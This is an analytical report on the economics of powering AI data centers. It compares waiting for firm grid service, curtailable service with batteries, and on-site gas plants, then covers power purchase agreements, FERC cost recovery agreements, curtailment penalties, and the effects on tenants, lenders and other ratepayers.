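Developers build costly on-site plants mainly to open sooner. This pays when the gain from opening early exceeds the costs of curtailed hours, equipment, more expensive power and the risk of delay. The gain is the profit per megawatt-year (one megawatt in use for a year) multiplied by the site's megawatts and the years saved. For a 200 MW site at the prices in one recent contract, opening three years early is worth about $1 billion more than waiting for firm service. Curtailable grid service is worth slightly more than on-site gas, but small changes in the inputs reverse that order.

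### What a year of earlier power is worth

IREN (2025), a company that rents out computing power, announced a five-year contract to supply Microsoft with GPUs for about $9.7 billion. The GPUs will go into 200 MW of new data centers in Childress, Texas. IREN is buying the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. The table uses these figures to estimate yearly profit per megawatt. The power price is the midpoint of Rabobank's range for grid supply, and the building and staff costs are assumptions.

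| Item | Per MW-year |
|---|---|
| Revenue: $9.7 billion over five years and 200 MW | $9.70 million |
| GPUs and related equipment, spread the same way | −$5.80 million |
| Grid power at $92.50 per MWh | −$0.81 million |
| Building, staff and upkeep | −$1.00 million |
| Profit before interest and tax | $2.09 million |

A 200 MW site would therefore make about $418 million a year. That is slightly too high, because IREN's 200 MW covers only the computing equipment, and the site also needs power for cooling.

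SemiAnalysis estimates an AI cloud's annual revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, close to IREN's price, and says that opening a 400 MW data center six months earlier is worth billions. The earlier opening would add at least $2 billion in revenue, but only about $418 million in profit at IREN's prices.

Even the profit figure holds only if the missed years are never made up. A data center that opens three years late may also close three years later, in which case the owner loses mainly the interest on postponed profits. The loss is much larger if the owner has already bought the GPUs, because they age even without power. Each idle year then costs up to $8.9 million per megawatt, which is the revenue minus the cost of power. IREN accepted some of this risk. According to TechInformed, it unconditionally guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations to Dell.

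Companies that develop leading AI models may value speed far more. SemiAnalysis reports prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt-year for large amounts of computing capacity available soon. It also estimates that a developer can earn over $100 billion per gigawatt-year by selling access to its models. SemiAnalysis argues that paying twice as much for faster power is an easy decision at such prices.

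### Three choices for a 200 MW site

If a data center is ready today but firm service is three years away, its operator can wait, connect now on curtailable service, or run on its own gas plant.

The curtailable site stops all computing for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, which is how often prices exceed New England's proposed trigger. Each hour costs about $203,000 in lost revenue, net of the savings on power. A one-hour battery for the full 200 MW gives the servers time to save their work. It costs about $83 million, assuming the same storage losses, aging and unit price as for the earlier 60 MW battery.

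The gas plant starts on time and supplies power at $132.50 per MWh, the midpoint of Rabobank's range for on-site generation.

| Over three years | Wait | Curtailable service and battery | On-site gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from opening early | $0 | $1,254 million | $1,254 million |
| Lost computing | $0 | −$53 million | $0 |
| Battery | $0 | −$83 million | $0 |
| Extra cost of power | $0 | $0 | −$210 million |
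| Gain over waiting | $0 | $1,118 million | $1,044 million |

A larger, four-hour battery would cost about $249 million more and could save at most $53 million of computing over the three years. At IREN's prices, it is therefore cheaper to stop the servers during a long curtailment than to buy the bigger battery to keep them running.

In PJM, interim customers also pay no capacity charge. That would save about $22 million a year for 200 MW at the July auction's price, more than the $18 million that curtailment costs. But interim service may not start until June 2029, and data centers without generators can't use it yet. An operator that wants to connect now has a better chance in SPP.

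The gas result probably understates the cost. Estimates of a plant's cost per MWh normally spread its construction cost over many years. An owner who moves to the grid after three years has to find another use for the plant or sell it.

### Which inputs change the ranking

The price of computing has the largest effect. The next table shows the same calculation with revenue 20% below IREN's and with revenue of $50 million per MW-year, which SemiAnalysis gives as the top price for near-term computing.

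| Revenue per MW-year | Wait | Curtailable service and battery | On-site gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.76 million | $0 | −$35 million | −$120 million |
| $9.70 million | $0 | $1.12 billion | $1.04 billion |
| $50 million | $0 | $25.06 billion | $25.22 billion |

If revenue is 20% lower, waiting is the best choice, because the GPUs barely earn back their cost. A change of that size is quite possible. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* cites an index in which the price of renting one common GPU by the year rose from about $1.95 to $2.65 an hour between May 2025 and May 2026. Hashrate Index notes that the same chip's price had crashed from its 2023 peak before that recovery.

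At $50 million, on-site gas becomes the best option because each curtailed hour costs over $1.1 million. However, it would lose that advantage if the gas plant started only eight days late.

The number of curtailed hours matters most in the middle case. Gas becomes the better choice if the grid operator curtails the site for more than about 209 hours a year, or 2.4% of the time. If PJM's demand-response calls had lasted nine hours on each of the nine days it made them in 2026, they would have totaled 81 hours. A non-firm customer would face more than that, because PJM would cut its service first and could also cut it when local lines are overloaded.

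Delay can hurt all three options. A six-month delay reduces the gain from a gas plant by about $174 million. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45 GW on-site plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Satellite analysis suggests the project will probably miss its 2027 opening.

If firm service arrives a year late, the operator who waited for it loses another $418 million, compared with another $18 million for the curtailable site if its temporary service lasts until firm service begins.

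The price of power matters little. The $40 per MWh premium for on-site gas equals 3.6% of IREN's revenue. Hashrate Index finds that cheap power adds only three or four percentage points to a computing company's margin, and considers a grid connection and quick access to power more valuable.

### Does a purchase agreement add supply?

Few data center companies build large power plants themselves. Most sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. The predictable income makes it easier for the plant's owner to borrow for construction.

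The largest recent example in PJM is Google's October 2026 deal with Constellation for 890 MW from nuclear upgrades, which both companies have confirmed. Knapp (2026), in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*, reports that the 20-year purchase supports more than $4.3 billion of work on turbines, steam generators, control systems and other equipment. That is about $4.8 million per megawatt.

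The 890 MW is new supply, though it will arrive in stages through 2032. The companies' separate 15-year agreement covers 2,700 MW from existing plants, so only about a quarter of the power in the two agreements is new.

A contract with a plant that would have run anyway does not help the region through a shortage. If a region has 1,000 MW of plants and 1,000 MW of demand, a new 200 MW data center leaves it 200 MW short, even if the data center has bought the output of an existing 200 MW plant. The contract determines who pays the plant and who has a predictable price.

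The exception is a plant that would otherwise close. Constellation says its June 2025 agreement with Meta guarantees another two decades of operation for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. Keeping a large plant open can be as useful as building one, but outsiders can't easily check whether the owner would have closed it. Constellation also says its 2,700 MW agreement with Google helps keep plants economically viable, which is a weaker claim than that they would have closed.

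Constellation's recent deals vary widely in how much new capacity they bring:

| Buyer | Main terms | New generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2026 | 890 MW for 20 years and 2,700 MW for 15 years | 890 MW |
| Amazon, September 2026 | 20 years, at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland | 190 MW |
| Meta, June 2025 | Two more decades of operation at Clinton | 30 MW |
| CyrusOne, February 2026 | 380 MW for a data center beside a Texas gas plant | None announced |

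The Amazon terms come from Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, and the CyrusOne terms from Constellation (2026). Existing plants would supply roughly 890 MW of the 920 MW in newly signed agreements that Constellation reported in its second-quarter results, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. This 890 MW matches the figure in the later Google deal only by coincidence. The other 30 MW is an upgrade at the Dresden plant that supports a contract with Walmart.

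A data center that needs new supply to qualify for firm service, as New England proposes, should check that its contract covers capacity as well as energy. A contract for energy alone could let the plant's owner sell the capacity to someone else. The contract should also specify who pays for replacement power if the plant is late.

### Cost recovery agreements

A data center that changes its plans can leave other customers paying for transmission lines built to serve it. Each year, a transmission owner collects a fixed sum, called its revenue requirement, from its customers to cover the cost of its network. If a new customer uses less transmission service than expected, the others pay more.

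In the June order, FERC preliminarily found that PJM needs a standard agreement to prevent this. PJM, the transmission owner and the eligible customer would sign it. The customer would have to promise a minimum contribution based on the megawatts it requested and post security, such as a bank guarantee.

Suppose a utility requests 200 MW for a data center at a transmission rate of $50,000 per MW-year, so it is expected to pay $10 million a year. If the data center uses only 80 MW, the utility pays $4 million in ordinary charges. Under an agreement that guaranteed the full amount, it would also pay the remaining $6 million. The transmission owner would credit that payment toward its revenue requirement, so other customers' rates would not rise to cover the shortfall.

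FERC has not settled how large the minimum should be. It asked PJM and the transmission owners to suggest a level, and said the amount could reflect how gradually a data center grows. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) interprets the contribution as covering part of the cost of the existing grid as well as new upgrades.

FERC wrote that it would require only the eligible customer, usually the utility or supplier, to sign the agreement. That customer would then need matching terms in its contract with the data center. In their summaries, Akin Gump and White & Case instead describe an agreement with the large load customer. To avoid charging twice for the same risk, FERC would let the utility count security that the data center has already posted under a retail agreement. FERC also asked whether a direct agreement between the data center and the transmission owner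 could replace the standard agreement.

Several companies have already signed direct agreements. Besides PECO's agreement with Amazon, FERC approved five between the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison and data center developers in March 2026. According to Orrick, these agreements generally include shortfall payments and termination fees, and the security covers an initial term, often ten years. A developer that commits for ten years and leaves the grid early may have to pay for both its own plant and the lines it no longer uses.

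State rules don't fully replace these agreements. Buckeye, the Ohio cooperative, told FERC that a retail tariff protects the utility serving the data center and that utility's other customers, but not other utilities that share the transmission costs. The Kansas regulator gave a similar warning about regional lines planned for data centers that never appear.

FERC has not yet decided how to protect deals already under way, so developers that are still negotiating would be wise to agree now on who pays if the rules change.

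### The real penalty for failing to curtail

At IREN's prices, a site that ignored a curtailment instruction for an hour would keep about $203,000 of income. If PJM charged only its hourly penalty, the site's supplier would pay about $48,000 at the illustrative transmission rate of $87,600 per MW-year used earlier, so the penalty alone would not make the site switch off.

The 120-day suspension of service in PJM's November proposal would cost a 200 MW site with no plant of its own about $585 million in lost revenue, more than a year's profit. The supplier that holds the transmission agreement will want the data center to compensate it for any penalties. The data center should ask for compensation if the supplier passes on an instruction too late.

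### Tenants and lenders

The company that owns a data center building often does not own the computers in it. Measured AI describes a chain in which a landlord owns the site and its grid connection, a cloud company leases the space, and a larger customer guarantees the rent. Each of these contracts has to allow for curtailment, or one company will be obliged to provide a service that another has the right to interrupt.

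Curtailment for 88 hours a year is about ten times the downtime that a 99.9% availability guarantee permits. The landlord can pay for enough backup power to meet the guarantee, or exclude grid curtailment from it and charge less. The exclusion should cover only cuts that the grid operator orders, because otherwise the landlord could blame the grid for its own equipment failures.

Some tenants may accept such terms. Analysys Mason's *Building AI data centres at half the cost* finds that a GPU cluster may lose only seconds or minutes of work in an outage, and that clusters in countries with reliable grids often have no backup generators for their full load. Owners reserve backup power for storage, networks and other equipment whose failure could lose data. But the loss from a brief outage is a poor guide to the loss from a nine-hour cut, during which the tenant also loses all the work the cluster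 would have done.

Lenders will probably worry more about a suspension than about an ordinary year of curtailment. Suppose the 200 MW site earns $1,578 million a year after power, building and staff costs, which is 1.32 times its annual debt payments of $1,200 million. Curtailment for 1% of the year lowers that ratio to 1.30, while a 120-day suspension lowers it to 0.83, leaving the owner unable to cover the debt payments from that year's income. A lender might therefore insist on backup power, a cash reserve or a fixed date for conversion to firm service.

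SPP's conditional service lasts at most seven years. That is long enough for a five-year contract like IREN's, but Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years* advises investors to favor projects whose main tenants have signed for 10 to 15 years. A lender to a 15-year project has to judge whether firm service will arrive before the conditional service ends.

Prepayments can reduce the amount at risk. Microsoft's 20% prepayment to IREN, about $1.9 billion, equals a third of the equipment cost. A smaller cloud company with a less certain power supply may find it harder to get such terms.

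### Who pays for the data center's power

In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Peterson Corio (2026), writing for Google, promises that other grid customers will bear none of the costs of the upgrades the company is supporting. The claim is plausible for the upgrades' direct cost, because Google's payments support the investment. However, taxpayers may share some of the risk. Constellation's *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future* lists a conditional federal loan of up to $5 billion for nuclear upgrades, announced three weeks after the Google deal.

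It is harder to say whether Google's deal protects other customers from higher market prices. New supply offsets some of the demand data centers add, which should hold prices down. But 890 MW would have covered at most 13% of the shortfall in PJM's July auction, and the price would probably have stayed at its cap. Google's 2,700 MW agreement could give the company more certainty about its own costs, but households remain exposed to any effect its new demand has on market prices.

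The effect on transmission bills depends on how the cost of new lines compares with the average. Imagine a zone with 10,000 MW of demand and $1 billion a year of shared transmission costs, or $100,000 per megawatt. A 200 MW data center joins:

| Data center's choice | Yearly cost of new lines | Cost per MW for everyone on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Joins, needs few upgrades | $10 million | About $99,000 |
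| Joins, needs many upgrades | $40 million | About $102,000 |
| Stays off the grid | $0 | $100,000 |

A data center that connects to the grid lowers other customers' transmission bills if it needs few upgrades and raises them if it needs many. One that stays off the grid leaves those bills unchanged, because it neither helps pay for the existing lines nor adds to transmission costs. Own generation therefore helps other customers most where new lines would be expensive.

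The cost recovery agreements would not solve the problem in the second case. FERC designed them for data centers that use less service than they requested, and it did not change the existing methods of sharing regional costs. A data center that arrives on time and uses its full 200 MW would pay about $20 million a year, half the cost of the lines built for it. Other customers would pay the rest unless PJM or state regulators assigned the cost differently.

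State regulators first need to know which power lines the data centers made necessary. FERC preliminarily found that PJM should publish a searchable list of upgrades needed for large loads, with their costs. Iowa's chief regulator told a federal-state meeting in February that states can't charge the right customers if they can't see what is causing the costs. The Energy Department's suggestion to track delayed and cancelled projects is similarly meant to help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible, as Howland reported.

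Building off the grid can also raise costs for other customers. Data center developers compete with utilities for turbines and fuel. A utility may have to pay more or wait longer for a plant that would serve all its customers. If the 20.7 GW of on-site gas plants that Cleanview counts as running or under construction ran around the clock, they would burn roughly 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, around 4% of US production. If that demand raised the price of gas, households would pay more for gas heating and for electricity from gas plants.
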